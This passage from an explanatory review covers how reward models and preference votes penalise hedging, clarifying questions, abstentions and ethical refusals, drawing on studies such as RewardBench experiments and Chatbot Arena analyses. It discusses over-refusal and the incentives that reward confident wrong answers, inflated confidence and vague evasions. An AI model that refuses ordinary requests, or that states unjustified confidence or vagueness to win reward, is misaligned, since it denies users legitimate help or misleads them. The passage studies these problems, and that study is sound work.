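Judges can also mark down hedging that expresses politeness rather than ignorance. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven language models rate two versions of job-interview answers with the same content, one confident and one with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems". The confident answers averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale and the hedged ones 2.61. The models' written assessments cited missing detail in 90% of the interviews with hedged answers and 80% of those with confident ones. Because the models rated each answer separately,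 this penalty cannot come from counting wins and ignoring how large they were.

### Adding a confidence score to the same answer

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence on reward models. They used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer. High confidence values were drawn at random from 7 to 10, and low ones from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored an answer higher when it stated high confidence, whether it was the better or the worse of the pair.

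Only the number differed between the two versions, so this is another presentation bias. Preferring high confidence is reasonable for the better answer, but it rewards unjustified confidence in the worse one. When the worse answer stated high confidence and the better one low confidence, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often than before. A model trained with DPO, which acts as its own reward model, showed the same pattern.

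They propose two changes to RLHF. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. (PPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used in RLHF.) Developers make two versions of each answer in a recorded comparison, one with high confidence and one with low. They then train the reward model to prefer the high-confidence version of the chosen answer and the low-confidence version of the rejected one. This needs no new labels, but it treats losing a comparison as a sign of being wrong. If a correct answer lost to a clearer one, the reward model would still learn to prefer the low-confidence version of the correct answer.

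The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during reinforcement learning. The language model gives an answer and a confidence score. The developers remove the confidence score, let the reward model score the answer by itself, and compute

reward = q + 2 × (q − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here q is the answer's score, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is 1, an answer that scores 3 earns 4.6 at 90% stated confidence and 1.4 at 10%. An answer that scores −1 earns −2.6 at 90% and 0.6 at 10%. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the reward for answers that score above the running average and lowers it for answers that score below it.

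However, the formula doesn't reward honest intermediate confidence. Because the adjustment is linear in s, a model earns the most by stating 100% whenever its answer's expected score is even slightly above average. The adjustment also depends on the reward model's score, so it rewards confidence in a wrong answer that the reward model scores highly.

PPO-M and PPO-C usually reduced calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When Llama 3 8B answered common-sense questions directly, its calibration error was 17.3 percentage points with standard PPO, 12.1 with PPO-M and 4.6 with PPO-C. Accuracy was about 77% with all three. Scores on two general tests of conversation and instruction-following stayed close to those of standard PPO.

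With PPO-M and PPO-C, the models became less overconfident overall but no better at identifying their mistakes. On the same questions, Leng and colleagues also measured how well stated confidence separated correct from wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Standard PPO scored 0.58, PPO-M 0.56 and PPO-C 0.58. On grade-school math problems answered without written working, the model was right about 11% of the time, and its calibration error fell only from 88 points to 84 with PPO-M and 80 with PPO-C.

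### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether newer reward models still penalize hedged sentences. They examined five models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and the older DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The questions came from four datasets covering grade-school math, academic subjects, factual knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. Each answer was written both plainly, as "The answer is...", and with a hedge, as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...".

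A reward model that is capable of judging the question should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

1. correct and plain
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

A judge following the order may mark down a correct answer for hedging, but must still rank it above any wrong answer. Between two wrong answers, the judge should prefer the hedged one because the hedge gives the reader a reason to check.

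All five reward models broke this order, usually preferring the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version in only 0.7% of pairs. Of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the only exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on factual questions, which preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time.

The penalty could also make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. On average, the reward models chose the correct answer 22.6 percentage points less often when it was hedged and the wrong one was plain than when both were plain. The drop was 27 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, which did worse than chance, choosing the hedged correct answer over the plain wrong one in 27% of pairs in math, 46% in academic subjects and 43% in the reasoning tasks.

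This design comes closest to isolating reward models' taste. The hedged and plain versions give the same answer, and the researchers know whether it is correct, so they can easily tell a proper penalty from a mistaken one. But the design doesn't show how the reward models acquired the bias. Human choices, AI-generated comparisons and the underlying language models could all have contributed.

### How to remove the hedging penalty

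A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and its final layer turns that list into a score. Fein and colleagues reasoned that much of the difference between hedged and plain answers might lie along a single direction in the space of activations. They removed that direction as follows:

1. Run hedged and plain versions of the same answers through the reward model and record the activation at the end of each one.
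2. Average the activations of the hedged answers, average those of the plain answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is the hedging direction, p.
3. For each new answer, measure how far its activation h points along p. This is the dot product p·h.
4. Subtract that part, so that h becomes h − α(p·h)p. With α = 1, nothing remains along p.
5. Pass the corrected activation to the final layer, which computes the score as usual.

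To see why this works, suppose an activation has only two numbers, the second tracks hedging, and the score is the first minus twice the second. A plain answer at (3, −1) scores 5, and the hedged version at (3, 1) scores 1. Removing the hedging direction sets the second number to zero, so both answers score 3. A real activation has far more numbers, and hedging affects many of them, so the method has to find the direction from averages.

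The correction requires no retraining. The researchers used about 500 questions from each of three sets and 1,172 from the fourth to find the direction, and tested the result on other questions. The table gives the share of pairs won by the hedged answer, averaged over the four sets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer: before → after | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer: before → after |
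|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% |
| DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% |

After the correction, hedging a correct answer made almost no difference to how often it beat an unhedged wrong one. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers more varied prompts, stayed at 70.1%. The correction changed the top-ranked response in 257 cases on that benchmark, and a separate AI model rated the new top responses as somewhat more uncertain than the old ones (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale).

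In a separate check, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell hedged answers from plain ones using the activations of the five reward models. It scored between 0.81 and 1.00, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance. After they removed one direction from the activations, it scored between 0.52 and 0.56. This supports the idea that a single direction carries most of the information about hedging.

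### What the correction leaves unsolved

The correction also weakens the appropriate penalty for needless hedges. On questions where the four newer reward models ranked the plain answers correctly, they originally scored a plain correct answer above a hedged one in 85% to 100% of pairs. After the correction, they did so in only 56% to 77%. Training language models on the corrected scores would therefore do less to discourage needless hedges.

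Removing too much can also destroy useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured whether each reward model favored higher confidence on questions it could judge correctly. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half as much left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B at 0.35, so developers have to choose how much to remove for each reward model separately.

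This kind of adjustment doesn't give a reward model any information about which answers are true. DeBERTa chose the correct answer only about half the time even when neither answer was hedged, and its accuracy stayed about the same after its bias against doubt was removed. The method also worked poorly on some other biases, including the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues used questions with checkable answers, and did not train a language model on the hedge-corrected scores to see whether it would express doubt more appropriately.

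A reward model that always ranked the four kinds of answer correctly could still discourage useful hedges. Suppose a language model is right in 90 of 100 cases and cannot identify the 10 wrong ones. The hedged version scores higher than the unhedged one in the 10 wrong cases and lower in the 90 correct ones. If the score gap is 1 point in either direction, hedging every answer lowers the average reward by 0.8 points. Hedging would raise the average only if the gap on wrong answers were more than nine times the gap on correct ones. A correct ranking doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't specify how much better one answer is than another. Removing the bias against doubt therefore fixes the third cause but not the first.

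### Vague answers can win where honest doubt loses

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often prefer vague answers, which seems to contradict all this. GPT-4o wrote a specific and a vague answer to each of 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research. Four reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs on average, and in more than half of pairs they disagreed with the majority of three expert judges, who were the researchers themselves. General-purpose language models acting as judges also favored vague answers more than the experts did.

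But the instructions for the vague version in this experiment asked for a broad overview that touched on many aspects without much detail about any of them, not for an admission of doubt. A vague answer can sound confident. Asked about the passport, a model could hedge by saying, "Four months should be enough, but I'm not sure, so check with the consulate," or be vague by saying, "Passport rules vary by country and depend on several factors, including the length of your stay." The hedged answer gives the traveler a specific claim and some idea of how far to trust it, while the vague one is too general to be wrong or to help the traveler decide whether to renew the passport.

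The two findings are compatible. If a reward model lowers the score for "I'm not sure" and raises it for broad generalities, a language model that doesn't know the answer can score higher by being vague than by admitting doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that judges may penalize vague statements less because they are harder to prove false. Neither they nor Fein and colleagues tested whether language models learn to give vague answers instead of admitting doubt.

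Retraining reduced the reward models' preference for vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer was vague, made the rejected answer vague, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the reward models chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the experts fell by about 23 points. Performance on RewardBench hardly changed. But the method can overcorrect. When the researchers used it against flattery, which the reward models already favored less than people did, disagreement with human judges rose from 41% to 44%.

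Developers could use similar pairs to teach a reward model to prefer a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. They would need to know which answers are wrong. They would also need pairs in which a plain correct answer beats a hedged correct one, or the reward model could learn to favor hedging everywhere.

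## Why do clarifying questions lose when only the next reply is judged?

A clarifying question, unlike a hedged answer, postpones the answer, so a judge who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with an unfinished exchange. But a question that is better on average can lose even when judges see the whole exchange, because most users may be happy with the model's best guess.

### A request with three readings

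Suppose that among users who ask a model when the football season starts, 60% mean soccer, 25% mean American football and 15% mean Australian rules football. If the model gives the date for soccer, the answer is worth 1 to the users who meant soccer and 0 to everyone else, so its average value is 0.6. If the model first asks which sport the user means, everyone gets the right date after a short delay, and the delayed answer is worth 0.8 to each of them.

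Asking is therefore better by 0.2 on average, but it leaves each soccer fan 0.2 worse off and everyone else 0.8 better off. If everyone votes for the conversation that is better for them, asking loses 60 to 40.

A reward model fitted to these votes would score the question 0.41 below the direct answer. A model that asked the question half the time before training would ask it 40% of the time afterward with β = 1, 31% with β = 0.5 and about 2% with β = 0.1. If developers collected five votes on each pair and kept only the majority's choice, the question would win 32% of the recorded comparisons.

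More generally, if a share p of users hold the most common reading, the direct answer has an average value of p. Asking is therefore better on average whenever p is below 80%, but it wins the vote only when p is below 50%. When p is between 50% and 80%, asking loses the vote even though it is the better reply.

The clarifying question could still win most comparisons if judges choose inconsistently when differences are small. If their choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula, with these values as scores, the question would win 55% of comparisons. If all the values were ten times as large, judges would be more consistent and the question would win only 47%.

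### What the judge sees

An exchange with a clarifying question has four messages: the user's request, the model's question, the user's reply and the model's answer. Judges usually choose between responses after seeing only the first two. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, describe the standard procedure, in which judges read the conversation so far and rank several candidates for the model's next reply. Nobody answers the clarifying question, so the comparison leaves out the final answer the user would have received.

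A judge who doesn't know what the user meant may choose the clarifying question, but only if they notice the ambiguity. A judge who thinks only of soccer sees a complete, correct answer next to a needless question, and never chooses the question. A judge who notices all three readings, knows how common each one is and considers the rest of the conversation will always choose the question, because it scores 0.8 and the answer scores 0.6.

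Sometimes the judge is the user. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two replies at each step (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*). They knew what they meant, but they had to judge a clarifying question before seeing what reply it would lead to. In the football example, the question would have won only 40% of their votes even if they had seen the finished exchange.

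Zhang and colleagues suspect that models often guess what a user means because judging one reply at a time favors complete but presumptuous answers. In their example, GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of "football". Their remedy is to label replies after simulating a further turn. Language model benchmarks often have a similar limitation. According to *When and What to Ask* (2026), which introduces a multi-turn test called AskBench, most benchmarks supply a fully specified request and grade only the final answer.

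### How often do judges choose the question?

Few studies measure this directly. The closest is a small vote in *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023). For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three people chose between answering a clarifying question first and receiving a list of answers to every possible reading. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the list in 33, with no majority in the other 8. All three preferred the clarifying question in 23 cases and the list in 5.

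This suggests that people don't simply dislike being asked. But the researchers told them that an answer fitting their intention would follow the question, and judges of a single reply don't see that answer. The alternative was also a full list, while models usually guess one reading. The vote therefore doesn't show how a question would fare against a confident guess in ordinary comparison data.

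Some indirect evidence comes from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 judged the answers. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) found questions in 13.8% of the dataset's preferred answers and 18.4% of its rejected ones. If questions occurred independently in the two answers of a pair, an answer with a question would win about 42% of comparisons against an answer without one. The true figure would be lower if some prompts tend to draw questions in both answers.

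However, the figure covers every question, including offers of further help, which is much more than requests for missing information. Answers that contain questions may also be worse in other ways, so we can't tell from these data whether asking caused their modest disadvantage.

### How often do people and models ask?

Shaikh and colleagues also compared models with people in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, language teaching and appeals for charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labeled the human and model messages, separating clarifying questions, which check what someone meant, from follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood.

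Teachers asked clarifying questions in 3.8% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6%. People asked them in 3.1% of messages in emotional support, and in 0.3% when asking for charitable donations. GPT-3.5 never asked one in either setting.

To see whether comparison training widens this gap, the researchers used the emotional-support conversations to test open models before and after that training. The Llama models were trained on human preferences, and the Mistral model on UltraFeedback.

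| Model | Training | Clarifying questions | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | Imitation only | 2.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 7B | Imitation, then DPO | 2.1% | 11.2% |
| Llama 7B | Imitation, then PPO | 2.6% | 12.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Imitation only | 0.5% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Imitation, then DPO | 0.9% | 16.0% |

Follow-up questions became less common in every case, but the rate of clarifying questions barely changed. However, the models became worse at clarifying where people had. Llama's agreement with people on when to clarify (0 is chance, 100 is perfect) fell from 14 to 5 with DPO and 7 with PPO. These figures rest on few cases, because people clarified in only about 3% of messages. Together, the results are weak evidence that comparison training removes clarifying questions, and better evidence that it discourages questions in general.

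Real conversations show a similar imbalance. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied users' conversations with OpenAI models and with Bing Chat. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their messages, while users did so in 6% of theirs. Human assistants in a separate dataset also clarified in only 2% of their messages, but users corrected a misunderstanding in just 3% of their messages to them, compared with 18% of their messages to the models. The tasks differed, which may explain some of this gap.

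The researchers used these logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests. After some of these requests, users had corrected the model, clarified something or asked for more, while the others had needed no such follow-up. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded appropriately to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but asked a clarifying or follow-up question in only 2% of the cases that called for one. The test relies on the assumption that a request that caused trouble for one model would cause trouble for any model, which won't always be true.

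Failure to notice ambiguity explains only part of this. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked for an answer, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even those that sought clarification most often did so on only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

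Su and Cardie attribute the difference to training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, but did not test this. Their prompt asked for an answer, which may have made clarifying questions less likely. Many models also classified clear user questions as ambiguous, so a model that asked for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity would ask too often.

### What a question costs over a whole conversation

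Counting questions doesn't show whether they are worth asking. In July 2026, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced a test called RegretBench in *One More Turn, Less Regret*. Each case has an ambiguous request and a hidden intended meaning. The model may ask up to five questions, a simulated user replies, and the model then commits to an answer. The score for the whole conversation is

reward = 1 if the model identifies the right meaning, otherwise 0, minus a charge for the text it writes, minus penalties

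The model is penalized when it asks a question that would not separate the possible meanings, asks again once the meaning is clear, or fails to commit to an answer. Some unhelpful user replies also count against it.

Regret is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference planner. The planner is a program that has been given the possible meanings and the questions that would distinguish them. The table's last column rescales regret so that 0 matches the planner and 1 matches the best strategy of answering immediately. The results are for factual questions and a cooperative user.

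| Model | Right meaning identified | Questions per conversation | Reward | Rescaled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (reasoning) | 73% | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | 0.002 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Success rate and reward can rank models differently. Llama 4 Scout identified the right meaning more often than DeepSeek V4 Flash, but got a lower reward because it asked nearly twice as many questions and incurred more penalties. Its reward was barely better than answering immediately would have given. K2-V2 almost never asked and was right only 39% of the time. K2-Think V2 was right far more often, but lost much more reward than it gained. Most of that loss came from the penalty for text, so the loss reflects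 how much the model wrote as well as how often it asked.

Most of these models asked roughly one question per conversation, so they no longer have the problem that the earlier studies found. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that AI assistants increasingly ask before answering. But even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the lowest rescaled regret, was slightly closer to the immediate answer than to the planner. Asking was less worthwhile when users were less cooperative. When the simulated user sometimes gave contradictory replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.3 questions instead of 1.1, and its reward fell from 0.57 to 0.40.

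In their scoring, Ta and colleagues treat every meaning as equally likely and exclude requests with one overwhelmingly dominant meaning. Both choices matter for the football example. With three equally common readings, a direct answer would average only 0.33, and the clarifying question would win two thirds of the votes. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about cases where most users share one reading and the vote favors the worse reply.

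The scoring also gives all mistakes the same weight. Deleting the wrong files would lose one point, just as naming the wrong film would. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that extra confirmation may be preferable when the stakes are high.

### When the question should lose

One pair in HH-RLHF begins with the request "Find the year Nebraska joined the union", and the human judge chose the reply "1867" over "What year?". The question deserved to lose because the request has only one sensible reading and the user was being asked for the fact they wanted. Hauptvogel and colleagues built an automatic labeler that relied on surface features such as length and vocabulary, and it chose "What year?". A rule that rewarded any reply for asking a question would make the same mistake.

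A sensible question can be worthless if the model cannot use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this problem as the main bottleneck in conversations that start from unclear requests. In the football example, asking is worth 0.8 only if the model gives the right date afterward. If it did so 70% of the time and the delay still subtracted 0.2, asking would be worth 0.5, less than the direct answer's 0.6.

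Telling models to ask more questions doesn't ensure that they ask at the right time. Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up like a trained therapist, but not to overdo it. Its follow-up questions rose from 11% of messages to 42%, compared with 28% for people. Its clarifying questions rose from zero to 1.2%, but their agreement with people's clarifying questions was slightly worse than chance. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), Qwen-72B asked for clarification on 24% of items, but only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task.

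For agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering, asking more questions also helps only up to a point. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that allowing a moderate number of questions raised success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but excessive questioning was counterproductive. In software engineering, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as the number of questions grew, success leveled off and the share the user could answer fell.

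Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. The assistant gave each person one response that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For half the participants, it first asked two questions about their preferences and followed their answers.

Those participants were more satisfied and accepted 60% of responses unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. Some of this was justified because the responses fitted their preferences better. But they also accepted more of the faulty responses (52% compared with 39%) and spent less time reviewing each response (an average of 55 seconds compared with 81). They were especially likely to accept faults in parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. Judges may therefore overrate an exchange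 after taking part in all of it, even though they may underrate it when they see only the question.

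## How do refusals and admissions of ignorance fare in side-by-side votes?

Both win far less often than ordinary answers. On Chatbot Arena, where people enter a prompt and vote between two models' answers, ordinary answers won 36% of comparisons. Replies in which a model declined because it lacked information or an ability won 16%, and those in which it declined on ethical grounds won 8%. Unlike clarifying questions, which lead to an answer, these replies usually leave the user with nothing to use.

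Abstentions and safety refusals need to be considered separately, because an abstention protects the person who asked, while a safety refusal mainly protects other people, who don't vote on the responses.

### Admitting ignorance or giving a false answer

Suppose a tenant asks how long the court allows for an appeal, and the model's best guess has an 80% chance of being right. If a right answer is worth 1 unit to the tenant, a wrong one −9, and an abstention 0, then guessing has an average value of −1, so the model should abstain. But a judge who knew the true deadline would prefer the guess in 80 of 100 comparisons, and a judge who didn't know it and simply wanted a date would prefer the guess every time.

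Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, measured how people react to abstentions and false answers. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, along with an AI's reply to every question. Some replies were correct. Others were believable but false answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for the experiment. In the rest, the AI said it was unable to answer. Participants learned only at the end that some answers were deliberately false.

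Participants were divided into five groups, which differed in how often the AI abstained and whether it gave a reason. The reason was either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

| Group | Replies seen: correct / false / abstention | Satisfaction: correct | Satisfaction: false | Satisfaction: abstention |
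|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | 9 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | – |
| Few, no reason given | 8 / 8 / 2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.23 |
| Few, with a reason | 8 / 8 / 2 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 1.91 |
| Many, no reason given | 7 / 7 / 4 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.24 |
| Many, with a reason | 7 / 7 / 4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.41 |

In every group that saw all three kinds of reply, participants preferred correct answers to false ones and false ones to abstentions. Giving a reason for abstaining raised satisfaction with rare abstentions from 1.23 to 1.91, but the smaller increase for frequent abstentions was not statistically significant. Even if every abstention had replaced a false answer, each rare one would have lowered satisfaction by about 1.1 points with a reason and about 1.8 points without.

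Participants noticed a difference in accuracy, rating correct answers at about 3.9 and false ones at about 3.1 on another five-point scale. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people value a definite answer for reasons other than its accuracy. But 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, so many participants may have thought the false answers were at least partly right. Some of the preference for false answers over abstentions could therefore come from participants failing to recognize the errors.

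Participants gave abstentions low scores, but they rated each reply separately, so the study doesn't directly show how often an abstention would lose a vote against a false answer. Nahar and colleagues expect that it often would. In their example, a model names State College as the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850 instead of expressing uncertainty. A user may suspect that the answer is wrong and still choose it, and training on such choices would reward guessing.

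The ratings also don't reflect the consequences of acting on a false answer. One question was how to prevent a person from choking during a seizure. Participants in the online survey lost nothing if the answer was false, but someone who followed it while trying to help a person having a seizure could cause harm.

Participants were much more favorable when the researchers asked about abstention in general. They largely agreed that refusing is more ethical for an AI than risking giving false information (an average of 4.1 out of 5), and tended to feel reassured when an AI acknowledges its limits instead of guessing (3.7). Their overall ratings of the AI did not differ significantly between the five groups, although the people who most disliked uncertainty rated the AI higher when it never abstained. People may therefore penalize abstention more when they judge each reply separately than when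 they judge the AI as a whole.

A model that abstains when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer. But participants rated the answers of an AI that sometimes abstained as no more accurate than those of an AI that never did. They were right in this experiment, because half of the answers were false in every group. The researchers had spread the abstentions evenly across questions instead of placing them where the AI would have been wrong, so the study doesn't show whether people would come to trust a model whose abstentions were well placed.

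### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence from real votes comes from *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025), which covers 49,938 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Each consists of one prompt, two answers and the user's vote for one answer or a tie. Pasch left out longer conversations, in which users might have rephrased a request to get around a refusal.

To find the refusals, Pasch labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a smaller language model, RoBERTa, to label the rest. RoBERTa's labels were correct for 88% of the hand-labeled answers held out of training. The labels separate refusals, in which the model doesn't attempt the task, from disclaimers, in which it states a limitation or concern but attempts the task anyway. They also separate ethical reasons, such as law, morality or safety, from technical ones, such as having no access to the current gold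 price. If an answer gave both kinds of reason, Pasch counted the reason as ethical.

Ethical refusals correspond roughly to safety refusals, but they also include objections to jokes in poor taste. Technical refusals include both abstentions and cases where the model lacked a tool for the task. The last column of the table excludes ties.

| Reply | Win | Loss | Tie | Share of decided votes won |
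|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Refusals lost less often than their low win rates suggest, because many comparisons ended in ties. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, tied 41% and lost about half. Many of the ties probably came from prompts that both models refused, which gave the user little to choose between. But when the other model answered normally, the win rate fell to 4% for ethical refusals and 13% for technical ones.

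Suppose developers discarded the ties and trained on the decided votes with β = 0.5, treating all opponents as one kind of answer. A model that initially refused half of these prompts on ethical grounds would end up refusing about 2.5% of them.

Disclaimers did much better than refusals. Judges may dislike hedged answers, but an answer with a caution still gives the user something. Ethical disclaimers won 27% of comparisons against normal answers, and technical disclaimers won 25%.

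Longer ethical refusals lost less badly, with a win rate about 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of extra length. Refusals closer in meaning to the prompt also did slightly better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Pasch takes this as a reason to offer explanations or alternatives instead of stock phrases. But these are correlations across different prompts, and Pasch did not test whether rewriting a refusal would change the vote.

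Users also accepted ethical refusals more readily when the request was plainly improper. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. Ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the others. On prompts flagged as illicit, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%, so they still lost more than twice as often as they won.

Many of the refusals may have deserved to lose. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds, and these often involved lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Refusing to help someone cheat in a single-player game leaves the user without help and protects nobody. The tool may miss some dangerous requests, so 70% is only a rough estimate of the share of these refusals that were needless.

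Users like refusals least when they are justified on ethical grounds. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies in 3,200 query-response pairs and found that most models still justify their refusals this way, which shifts the blame onto the user.

### When the benefit goes to someone else

Suppose 100 people ask a model for the home address of a named private person. A refusal leaves each of them 1 unit worse off, because they have to find the address some other way or give up. One of the 100 is a stalker, and refusing that request prevents 500 units of harm to the person at the address. The average value of refusing is therefore (500 − 100) / 100 = +4 units per request. But if the users vote between a refusal and the address, the refusal loses all 100 comparisons.

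In the passport example, recording how much the warning improved each answer would have revealed the warning's value, because the traveler receives the benefit. Asking these users how much they minded the refusal would not reveal the refusal's value, because none of them benefits from it. Each would report a loss of 1 unit, and the stalker might report a much larger one. These reports would be accurate, and a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still score the refusal below the answer. Asking again a month later would not help, because the users still would have gained nothing.

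Judges will see the refusal's benefit only if they count harm to other people. Even then, as with the warning, a judge who knew how each case turned out would choose the refusal in only 1 of the 100 comparisons. A judge who didn't know the outcomes but estimated the odds correctly would choose it every time.

The example also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, which may not be true if another model will answer. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how people choose between safe and risky prompts, and between models that may refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but they also refused more often, which let lower-quality open-source models compete for the risky prompts.

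If the stalker could get the address from another model four times out of five, the refusals would prevent an average of 100 units of harm, no more than the users lose. Harmless users could also switch models and reduce their losses. The value of a refusal therefore depends on what other models do. Applying the same rules to all models would remove some of these alternatives, but Kireyev and Vitorino find that it could also concentrate the market in favor of proprietary models.

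### AI judges are more favorable to refusals

GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B chose ethical refusals more often than users did when judging the same Chatbot Arena comparisons (Pasch, 2025, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*). Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge, 27% with Llama, and 8% with users.

Part of this increase came from the AI judges declaring fewer ties. The table shows the share of decided votes that each kind of reply won.

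| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 14% | 38% | 32% |

Users penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges, Llama and GPT-4o, penalized technical refusals more. This pattern held after Pasch adjusted for each reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and the type of reply it was compared with. With these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal lowered it by about 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama.

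AI judges don't favor declining in general. Pasch suggests that they treat an ethical refusal as responsible behavior because developers have trained them to avoid harmful content, but the study did not test this explanation. It also didn't establish which refusals were justified, so the AI judges may have been considering harm to others that users ignored, or they may have been rewarding cautious wording.

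Either way, ethical refusals lost most of their decided votes. An AI judge with these preferences would weaken the pressure against refusals but not reverse it on average. Pasch worries that, because developers increasingly use such judges in training as well as testing, the judges' preferences could make models refuse more than users want. Pasch did not train a model to test this.

### Refusing too much

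Over-refusal means declining when an answer would have been better. In the address example, refusing is worthwhile only if more than 1 request in 500 would lead to the harm. If only 1 in 1,000 led to it, users would lose 1,000 units from refusals for every 500 the refusals saved, so the model should answer.

You can't tell from users' votes which side of this threshold a request is on, because the refusal loses every vote either way. Telling judges to choose the less harmful answer doesn't help either. If they considered only the chance of harm to others, they would choose the refusal every time, whether 1 request in 100 was dangerous or 1 in a million. Training on their choices would teach the model to refuse in both cases.

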